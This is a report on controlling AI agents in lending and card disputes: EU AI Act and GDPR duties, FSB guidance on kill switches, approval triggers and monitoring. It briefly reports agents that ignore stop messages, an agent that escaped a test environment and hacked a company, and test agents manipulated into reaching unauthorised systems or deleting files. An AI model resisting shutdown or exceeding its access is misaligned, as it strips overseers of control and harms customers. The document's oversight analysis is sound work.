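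Rewarding people for stopping is difficult because most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. Suppose a needless stop costs €2,000 and an undetected fault costs €100,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, 20 stops cost €40,000 and on average prevent one €100,000 loss, but the other 19 are unnecessary. If a manager criticises staff for the unnecessary stops, they will soon be unwilling to make the necessary ones too.

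Managers should therefore judge a stop by what the person could see at the time. They should not count the resulting delay against that person's performance figures or bonus. They should also review unexplained overrides as closely as needless stops.

A bank can also test its approval prompts as the experiment did, by occasionally showing staff a clearly harmful request that the software will never carry out. If most staff approve it, the prompt isn't working, and the bank should replace it with a hard limit.

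## Credit decisions under EU law: the power to stop and the right to an explanation

When a bank uses AI to help decide who gets a loan, EU law limits the bank's choice of how to oversee the AI. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out what staff must be able to understand, override and stop. Data protection law and consumer credit law give applicants the right to an explanation and a human review.

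Suppose Anna applies online for a €15,000 car loan. One agent reads her payslips, and another checks them for forgery. A scoring agent estimates how likely she is to repay, and a letter agent drafts the decision. A loan officer can open the file before the letter goes out. Anna has two part-time jobs, but the payslip agent misses one and records her monthly income as €1,900 instead of €2,600. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, and the letter agent drafts a refusal.

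### Which agents count as high-risk

Many of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists some of these, and point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates individual people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for this classification: a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and scoring systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

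Anna's scoring agent is therefore high-risk. The forgery checker probably isn't, because point 5(b) exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The recital describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law", so a bank shouldn't assume that anything it labels a fraud check is exempt. The exemption also leaves a gap, since a false fraud alert can end an application before it is scored.

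A company is not a natural person, so a bakery that borrows as a company falls outside point 5(b). If the bank also scores the baker personally, that score is probably covered.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of financial uses on each side of the line.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Producing a score that another company uses to decide on a loan or phone contract | Yes |
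| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Helping an applicant fill in the form | No, if it plays no part in the assessment |
| Valuing collateral | No, if it looks only at the asset |
| Monitoring existing loans for the bank's own risk management | No |
| Handling complaints about a refusal | No, if it doesn't reassess creditworthiness |
| Lending a client money against securities the client already owns | No |

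Trading is not on the list either, though EU trading rules already require a way to cancel orders.

The payslip agent is harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission applies this exemption to an AI that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, an agent that only extracts figures from payslips might be exempt if the loan officer checks them. Nobody checked them in Anna's case, and the missing payslip decided the outcome.

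Splitting the workflow into separate agents may not keep the simpler ones out of the high-risk category. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If the bank runs the four agents as one product for deciding loans, the whole product is probably high-risk. The guidelines also affect general-purpose agent platforms. To avoid the high-risk duties, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises suppliers to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A bank that used such a platform for credit scoring despite the exclusion could take on the supplier's duties.

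### What the loan officer must be able to do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring agent is both. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and lists five abilities that the system must give them.

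| Ability | In Anna's case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the workflow handles multiple jobs badly, and can see an unusual rise in refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer keeps in mind that Anna's score could be wrong even if it looks plausible |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows what chance of default the score stands for, and how uncertain it is |
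| Disregard, override or reverse an output | The officer can approve Anna despite her score, or reopen her file after a refusal |
| Intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The officer can halt the scoring and the letters for everyone |

The last two are different powers, and a bank needs both. Suppose it receives 600 applications a day, one applicant in 20 has a second job, and the payslip agent always misses it. The bank then has 30 applications a day with the wrong income. If an officer notices after two days, the stop protects later applicants, but the bank still has 60 files to correct.

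Article 14 requires the stop to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state" but does not define that phrase. For open applications, a safe state probably means that the bank has neither approved nor refused them, no drafted letters can go out, and staff can continue by hand. If an applicant has already signed an agreement and is waiting to pay a car dealer, the safe course may be to finish that payment.

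The article also sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't mention workflows with several agents. If a button stopped only the scoring agent, the letter agent could still send refusals it had already drafted. Some models keep running after a stop message, so a bank could hardly claim that a button that only sends one meets the requirement.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan. The Act requires checks by two people only for certain biometric identifications, such as those based on faces. Under the AI Act, a bank could let the workflow decide routine cases while officers watch it, but data protection law makes that harder.

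### Instructions, records and the duty to suspend

The officer's powers depend partly on the information the provider supplies. Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures in enough detail for the deployer to interpret its output. If testing showed that the workflow often misses applicants' second jobs, the provider should warn the bank in the instructions.

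Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. These logs may not cover the entire workflow. If the payslip agent is legally a separate, low-risk system, the scoring agent's log might show that it received an income of €1,900 but not which payslips that figure came from. The bank should log the handover between agents even where the Act doesn't require it.

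The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as deployer. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make the decision. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is short for lending, because Anna might learn of the mistake only when she applies elsewhere a year later. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, and that law may set a longer period.

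Article 26 also requires a bank to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Banks fulfil the article's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law. The text applies this provision to monitoring and doesn't mention suspension, so a bank would be unwise to assume that following those rules excuses it from suspending a faulty system.

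### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

| Date | What applies to lending |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
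| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, formally including the right to an explanation in Article 86 |
| 20 November 2026 | The deadline for national laws to apply the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's classification of credit scoring as high-risk, and Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 |

Existing systems may be exempt for longer. If a bank puts a scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the bank significantly changes the system's design. A traditional scoring formula might stay the same for years, but agent workflows change more often. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, though a supervisor could reasonably decide that it does if the new model interprets payslips or weighs income differently.

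The guidelines on classification are also not yet final. The Commission published a draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### When a score counts as the decision

Until those duties apply, Anna's main protection comes from the GDPR and consumer credit law. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

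In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a company that only supplies a score makes such a decision. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

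The Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if another company, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, both companies might avoid having to explain the score, because the agency would argue that it hadn't decided anything and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated it.

The same reasoning applies to a loan officer who almost always follows the scoring agent. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the threshold. If officers approve 10, the score effectively decides. If they examine each file properly and approve 250, the bank has a much better argument that people decide. The approval rate alone doesn't show who decides, because officers could examine every file carefully and still agree with most scores. European data protection authorities look at whether the reviewer has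 the authority and competence to change the result and whether they consider all the relevant data.

### Which agent decided Anna's case

In a multi-agent workflow, several outputs could count as the decision. The letter contains the refusal, but the letter agent may only have put the score into words. The score is the most obvious candidate, although it would have been high enough with the correct income. The orchestrator's routing may also count, because if it sends only borderline files to the officer, it has effectively decided that nobody will review the others.

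No ruling yet settles how SCHUFA applies to a chain of agents. A sensible test is whether an output could decide the application without proper human review. Under that test, SCHUFA would cover the score and any fraud alert that automatically ends an application. It would not cover the income figure, which is a fact about Anna rather than a judgement of her, but an explanation that left out the figure would be useless to her.

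The bank can check this by rerunning old applications with one agent's output changed. Suppose it corrects the income figure in 200 refused files and 90 are then approved. The payslip agent then has a large effect on who gets a loan, whatever its legal classification, and the bank should oversee it accordingly.

If the bank runs all the agents itself, it can't blame another company for the decision. If it uses an outside scoring service, the bank and the service may both owe Anna an explanation, so their contract should give the bank access to the information it needs to provide one.

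### What explanation Anna can demand

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result could be one acceptable approach.

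For Anna, that might mean being told, "We recorded your income as €1,900 a month. With an income of €2,600 and everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan." She would see at once that the bank had missed one of her jobs.

The bank should work this out by rerunning the scoring agent with a different income, not by relying on the letter agent's account of the refusal, which may not match what happened. If the scoring agent is a language model, its score may vary between identical runs, so the bank would have to repeat the test several times and might still not get a firm answer. That is a good reason to have agents prepare the file and leave the scoring to a fixed statistical model.

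Under the same ruling, a company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's rights.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out another right to an explanation, under the AI Act. It applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Anna could ask for an explanation even if an officer had made the final choice.

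The Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but it did not postpone Article 86. Until December 2027, a bank can argue that the article does not yet cover any credit-scoring system, so Anna would be better off relying on other rights. Even after that, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's equivalent right may limit the article's practical effect.

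The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may help Anna more. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their view and request that a person review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses the application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive takes effect through national laws, so Anna's rights depend partly on whether her country has adopted them.

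BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, calls for explanations that allow people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "your score was too low" would fail, because Anna would still not know about the missing payslip. The explanation also needs to direct her to someone who can correct the error. If a complaints agent answers her appeal by sending the same income figure to the scoring agent, she will get the same refusal.

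### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The lender normally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the main reasons or say how to request them. Under the federal rules, known as Regulation B, the lender can't just cite internal standards or a failure to reach the required score. In Anna's case, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be specific enough, but it wouldn't tell her what income the bank had recorded.

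The American duty applies whether or not the lender used AI, so no one has to decide which agent made the decision. It also covers business credit, so a small bakery could obtain reasons too. But it gives neither applicant a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to understand easily. It added in 2023 that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects. But the duty to give reasons comes from the statute, which only Congress can repeal.

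### Can loan officers catch a biased recommendation?

EU law relies heavily on people to notice when an AI system is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested how well such oversight prevents discrimination. Most of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

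They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant received a small loan that tripled in value, then chose how much to repay. The researchers trained two AI tools on the results to predict who would repay well. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" tool used neither characteristic.

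Next, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the human resources professionals chose whom to hire for an adding-up task. One group had no AI, another had the fair tool and a third had the generic tool. The professionals earned money based on how much their chosen applicants repaid or how many sums they solved. Those with an AI tool could see how each characteristic affected its grade, and those with the generic tool knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

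The professionals followed both tools equally often, but neither one closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool they favoured men. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

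Gaudeul and colleagues describe the results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias. For a bank, the more worrying result is that the professionals relied equally on the fair tool and on one they knew could discriminate. So a bank can't assume that officers who often disagree with the AI will disagree in the right cases.

The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. But participants' stated preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI. The fair tool didn't remove people's biases, but it doesn't seem to have increased their effect either.

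The experiment differs from real lending in ways that could matter. The sums were small, and participants chose between two people instead of approving or refusing one. They were also paid for picking applicants who performed well, not for being fair, but a bank that ties bonuses to repayment gives its officers a similar incentive.

### Whether training and monitoring help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the experiment left out much of what Article 26 requires. Participants were warned about the generic tool, but they had no training in when to override it and no supervisor checking their choices. In interviews afterwards, some asked for clearer guidance on overriding the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Participants also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. An officer who has the authority the law requires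 may still not use it for fear of annoying a manager.

Training probably helps, but the evidence is thin. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates, sometimes with racially biased simulated AI recommendations. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with positive or negative ideas. The exercise was brief and its effect was modest, and the effect may not last through months of loan decisions.

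The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general training duty. Firms must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but for credit scoring it starts only in December 2027.

Monitoring can catch problems that training misses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the scoring agent recommends approving 600 of each. After officers make their changes, the bank approves 630 men and 570 women. Each override might look reasonable by itself, but the totals are a reason to review them together. Comparing the agent's recommendations with actual repayments could also reveal bias in the score.

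To check for ethnic bias, a bank may need sensitive data that it normally can't use. As an exception, the Digital Omnibus lets firms that use AI process such data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Feedback is harder to provide for refusals. The bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but never finds out whether Anna would have. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and follow their repayments. Some would default, but the bank would learn whether it had been refusing reliable borrowers because of the score or the officers' decisions. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. Officers would also learn the most from such a sample in those cases.

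## The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance and what banks have done

EU credit law will require a lending system to have a stop procedure, but it leaves banks to decide who should use the procedure and who deals with waiting applicants. It also doesn't cover most other work that banks can give to agents, such as settling card disputes. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published voluntary guidance on AI for every kind of financial firm. It covers the control of agents in more detail than the EU's AI Act does.

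### Twelve practices without legal force

The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and of the international bodies that set standards for banks, insurers and markets. Its decisions are not legally binding. It published a draft of its *Sound Practices* on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. Respondents included bankers' associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, as well as small AI companies (FSB, 2026). The FSB published the final text on 15 October.

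Four of the twelve practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight concern individual uses. Practice 10, on human oversight, and Practice 8, on explainability and transparency, are the most relevant to stopping a workflow. The FSB describes the practices as a menu. A large bank that uses AI in a critical function may need all of them, while a small firm with a low-risk tool can pick the relevant ones or adapt them. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, though some would help with those risks.

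The practices aren't legally binding, and following them doesn't excuse a bank from any law. Even so, Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, describes them as likely to influence supervisors. A supervisor inspecting a bank's agents needs a list of questions and could use the practices as one.

### Ability, authority and incentive

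Under Practice 10, oversight is meaningful only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A better kill switch would improve only their ability. It would have helped Summer Yue, who had the authority and incentive to stop her email agent but could not do it from her phone. It would not have helped Knight Capital's technology staff, who faced no known technical obstacle to disconnecting the router but had not been told when they should. Nor would it help with a loan officer whose bonus depends on volume, who may have a stop button and permission to press it but still prefer not to.

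The FSB recommends that people who did not help design a system monitor it after launch, because they will judge it more objectively. But they will also know less about how it works. A bank can manage this by giving the monitoring team the power to stop the workflow and keeping a developer on call to find the cause of any problem. The monitoring team shouldn't repeat Knight's mistake of waiting for a diagnosis before acting.

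The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of people's oversight decisions. It also wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, which it calls rubber-stamping, though these reviewers may be right to approve everything.

Suppose an employee has approved 500 card refunds in a row. If 2% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, the chance that all 500 were correct is about 1 in 24,000, so the employee has almost certainly missed some errors. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 61%, so the employee may not have missed any. The bank therefore needs to estimate the error rate separately, by having a second team recheck a random sample. If the team rechecks 300 recommendations and finds no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

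Firms should also investigate when people keep overriding an agent, because the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal. The FSB suggests using records of overrides to improve the AI system, but the system could then learn people's own preferences. In the European Commission researchers' lending experiment, such preferences affected whom professionals chose, with or without AI. A bank should therefore check whether the overrides were correct before training a system on them.

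### From full shutdown to manual work

The FSB's draft describes kill switches more broadly than the trading rules do. They range from a complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, to "graduated degradation", in which a system moves in stages from autonomous to human operation. The staged approach suits services that customers still need during a fault.

Suppose a bank uses three agents to handle 2,000 card disputes a day. One reads the customer's complaint, another compares it with the card records, and a third issues a refund or drafts a refusal. A person already checks the 60 disputes that involve more than €1,000. The bank could set up three modes, with these staffing needs for an eight-hour day.

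| Mode | What the agents do | What staff do | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Decide all but the largest disputes | Check 60 cases at 5 minutes each | 1 |
| Restricted | Prepare every case | Decide 2,000 cases at 3 minutes each | 13 |
| Manual | Nothing | Handle 2,000 cases at 15 minutes each | 63 |

If the bank has kept 20 people who can do this work, it can run the restricted mode indefinitely. In manual mode, those 20 people clear 640 cases a day while the backlog grows by 1,360 a day. After five days, 6,800 customers are waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to order a full shutdown, even when it is the right decision. The 15-minute figure may also be optimistic if nobody has handled a dispute from start to finish for two years. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a trade report on the final text, lists loss of staff skills among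 the risks that the FSB identified.

The restricted mode is safe only if the fault is in the agents' decisions. If the first agent misreads complaints, staff who spend three minutes on its summary will approve the wrong refunds. The bank then has to turn off that agent as well, which slows the work.

The FSB also suggests defining triggers that move a system from one form of oversight to another, based on its measured performance or a user's request. A poorly chosen trigger will go off by chance. Suppose staff recheck 50 cases a day, and the workflow drops to restricted mode if more than 3% are wrong. If the true error rate is a harmless 1%, the sample will still contain two or more errors about once every 11 days, and 13 people will have to leave their other work. With a sample of 200, a false alarm happens less than once in 200 days. The larger sample also detects a real problem more reliably.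 If the error rate rises to 6%, the sample of 200 triggers the change on the first day 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the sample of 50.

Practice 10 in the June draft sets no time limit for a stop. It also doesn't call for firms to test whether the kill switch reaches every agent, or to define the state the system should be in after it stops. Practice 11, on cyber and technology risks, does call for firms to run scenario tests of how they would recover from disruption. A bank could easily include a shutdown of its agents in those tests and learn how many cases its 20 people actually clear in a day.

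### Controls written for agents

The draft adds a list of steps for generative AI and agents. Most of them limit what an agent can do before anyone has to stop it. The table applies some of these steps to the card disputes.

| Step in the draft | In the dispute workflow | How it helps with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identifier | The refund agent and any helpers it starts have separate IDs | Staff can cut off one agent and trace what it did |
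| Define prohibited actions | No agent may change a customer's bank details | A fault has fewer ways to cause harm |
| Require approval at set points | The refund agent must ask before acting outside its assigned case | A person sees unusual steps before they take effect |
| Limit contact with outside systems until the agent has proved safe | At first the agents can't email shops | Staff have fewer outside effects to correct |
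| Control payments | Two people approve refunds above €5,000, and staff send the money | The agent can't pay anyone by itself |
| Test how agents interact, before and after launch | Testers give the first agent a misleading complaint and watch the other two | The bank learns whether an error spreads |

The payment controls are the strictest. The draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, and denying agents direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out each transaction. Denying access works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. But it also removes much of the speed that made the bank want agents, so it makes most sense for large sums and customers' own funds.

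When two people must approve a decision, the second catches fewer errors if they trust the first. If each would miss 40% of errors and they judge independently, 16% of errors get past both, but if the second simply agrees with the first, 40% do. The second reviewer should therefore see the complaint and the card records before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

Practice 11 applies the same approach to access rights, so each agent and sub-agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The draft also recommends access controls that can change or withdraw permissions in real time, which would let a bank reduce a misbehaving agent's access without stopping every workflow. The bank would still have to make sure cancellations reach queued work and outside services.

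### Explaining a chain of steps

Practice 8 distinguishes explainability from transparency, which is the extent to which the right people receive information about a system. For example, a bank can publish a lot of information about a model that nobody fully understands.

The FSB applies two levels of explanation to agents. Global explainability covers how the system usually behaves, which in the dispute workflow would mean the common routes from complaint to refund. Local explainability covers one result, so it would trace the steps, tools and intermediate decisions behind a particular €1,400 refund. When agents act in sequence, looking only at the final output may not be enough.

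Suppose agents handle each dispute in 12 steps and get each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 11% of disputes will contain at least one error. Some of these errors will not show in the result. For example, an agent might refund the correct amount after reading another customer's account. The FSB describes the assessment of agents as a live area of research, because a firm has to judge whether an agent's actions along the way were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal.

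The draft therefore suggests recording the agent's reasoning each time it decides something by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. If the bank wants fair decisions but the log shows that an agent counted every closed case as a success, the bank can catch the problem before any customer complains.

These records could amount to 24,000 steps a day in the example, far more than anyone can read. The two levels of explanation help because, if the bank knows the usual routes, software can pick out cases that depart from them, such as a card dispute in which an agent opens payroll records. The draft mentions this kind of unusual access as a possible sign that an agent is going beyond its task. It also describes "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, in which AI monitors performance and alerts people who remain in control. The monitoring system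 should preferably use a different model from the agents, since two copies of one model may misread the same document in the same way.

In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities from Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' AI models without relying on the banks' explanations.

### When explanations fall short

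If a bank can't explain a system well enough, Practice 8 allows it to use compensating controls. These include limits on what the system may do, comparison with a rival model, stress tests, stricter control of data, more validation and closer human oversight. The FSB considers these controls particularly important for high-risk uses. If the remaining risk is still more than the bank is willing to accept, the bank should consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if that system performs worse.

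Using human oversight in this way is somewhat circular. Under Practice 10, overseers should be able to assess the system's outputs and understand its limits, but the bank needs the extra oversight because people can't understand the system well, and adding reviewers will not solve that problem.

Human approval can help when there is something outside the model to check. An employee can see that an agent refunded €1,400 when the customer asked for €140, without knowing how the agent read the complaint. The employee would find it much harder to say whether a risk score of 62 should have been 70, because there is nothing to compare it with. When an agent produces a score, limits and tests against a simpler model are more useful than another approval.

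Under the draft, banks don't have to disclose their use of AI in every case, though they may tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot or when AI could materially affect a decision about them. Banks may also let customers opt out or ask for a human review. EU consumer credit law, by contrast, gives applicants a right to a human review in the cases it covers.

### What the final text changed

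The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes three main changes for agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and they should oversee riskier uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

Several incidents in 2026 had made policymakers worry that AI systems could get around safeguards. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB gave other reasons for the changes: comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks of agents.

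The June draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value. Asking for clear triggers goes further, because a bank has to write down in advance what counts as risky. For the card disputes, the bank might combine several triggers.

| Trigger for approval | What it sends to a person | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above €1,000 | The largest losses | A fault that issues thousands of small refunds |
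| The agent reports low confidence | Unclear complaints | A mistake the agent is confident about |
| The customer's bank details changed this month | Many account takeovers | Fraud through an old account |
| The agent tries to use a tool outside its task | An attempt to open payroll records | Misuse of a tool it may use |

Software can apply three of these triggers without asking the model anything. The confidence trigger depends on the agent's own report, so the bank shouldn't use it alone. If the four together select 220 of the 2,000 cases and each takes five minutes to review, staff need about 18 hours a day. The bank has to fund that work, which is more than two full-time jobs, or the reviews will become careless.

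Removing the "synthetic employees" idea was sensible, because comparing agents to employees encourages managers to expect things from agents that they would expect from people. The draft had recommended the idea for firms as their number of agents grows, and it had some practical value. Like employees, agents need an identity, limited permissions, someone responsible for them, and a procedure for withdrawing access when their work ends.

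An agent told to close every dispute within 24 hours might refund everybody, which a new employee would know not to do. In its final text, the Financial Stability Board cautions that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to The Express Tribune. A manager can also usually stop an employee by asking, whereas the six models in Munirathinam's simulated task stopped in fewer than a quarter of runs. Copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake at the same time, because their habits don't vary as employees' do.

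DIGIT reports that the final version also added material on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

### What firms have done so far

According to the FSB, banks are rapidly building AI into operations and risk management, but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in the parts of the bank that deal with customers and markets. One reason is concern about explainability.

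One large international bank postponed the launch of a machine-learning model it had developed for its trading business and kept its existing program, which didn't use AI. The bank had expected the new model to outperform the old program, but in tests it was not consistently better, including on stability. The model was also harder to assess, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. Stopping a system is easiest before it has any customers, and this bank could also keep using its existing program.

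DIGIT reports that during a large life insurer's tests, testers could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no authority to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Results like these are a good reason to restrict an agent's permissions before launch.

Other banks have concentrated on their suppliers. The FSB describes a group of international banks that apply the same controls to bought AI as to their own, with extra steps where the supplier reveals little. They ask for standard disclosures, and if these have gaps, they may run their own tests or ask for indemnities. They also read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved, and their contracts require suppliers to notify them of changes. A supplier's update can change how an agent responds to a halt order, so the bank should repeat its halt tests after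 every update. To do that, it needs to know when an update happens.

Practice 12, on suppliers, asks firms with high-risk uses to have an exit strategy, such as another supplier or a way to continue the service by hand. These options protect against different failures. A second supplier helps if the first has an outage, but helps less if the bank's own instructions or data caused the fault, because the new model would receive them too.

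In the UK, a group of firms and authorities called the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group maintains a library of disaster scenarios for financial firms to rehearse. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses generative AI and agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts, and use them to steal data and make unauthorised transactions. A firm that had rehearsed only the shutdown of its known agents would do badly in this scenario, because the new accounts appear to belong to people. It would also have to find and freeze every account created since the attack began.

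The case studies are useful as examples, but they are weak evidence that firms in general can stop their agents. They don't name the firms, and none gives the time it took to halt a live workflow or the number of agents that kept running.

### How much the guidance should prescribe

The FSB asked respondents whether the practices were clear enough to use and flexible enough to cover newer types of AI. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large financial firms, replied in July and welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026).

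The guidance can reasonably stay general, because an agent that searches internal policies doesn't need the same kill switch as one that moves customers' money, and a detailed rule written in June 2026 could be out of date within a year. Case studies are an especially poor basis for rules, because a control that suited one international bank may make no sense at a small insurer.

Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" leave a great deal to the bank's judgment. A bank could read all twelve practices, decide that its present arrangements are proportionate, and change nothing, and nobody could show that it had broken a rule. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had processes to comply with a binding rule, but the accident still happened, so firms' own assessments of their controls are hardly a reliable safeguard under voluntary guidance.

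The advocacy group Better Markets broadly accepted the FSB's list of benefits and risks. Its *Response to Consultation* called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That qualification matters because banks' backup plans can conflict. Suppose ten banks handle disputes with agents from the same supplier, and each plans to switch to the same second supplier if necessary. Each plan looks sound when a supervisor examines it alone, but the second supplier may not have the capacity to take on all ten at once. The FSB does suggest joint exercises with suppliers, though taking part is also voluntary.

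In a July speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She also chairs the FSB committee to which the GFMA addressed its letter. Her position is compatible with the final text's stricter approach to risky uses, but it makes the classification of each use more important. If a bank labels its refund agent low-risk because each refund is small, most of the extra oversight no longer applies.

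EU trading rules show how much difference legal force and precise wording can make.

| | FSB practices | ESMA's 2026 briefing | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Not binding, but national supervisors will use it in inspections | Binding |
| What it covers | All AI in financial firms | Algorithmic trading, including trading that uses AI | Algorithmic trading |
| What it asks of a stop | A kill switch is one of several forms of oversight a firm may choose | Firms should consider retesting when they change the kill switch's logic | The firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately, and test its shutdown arrangements every year |

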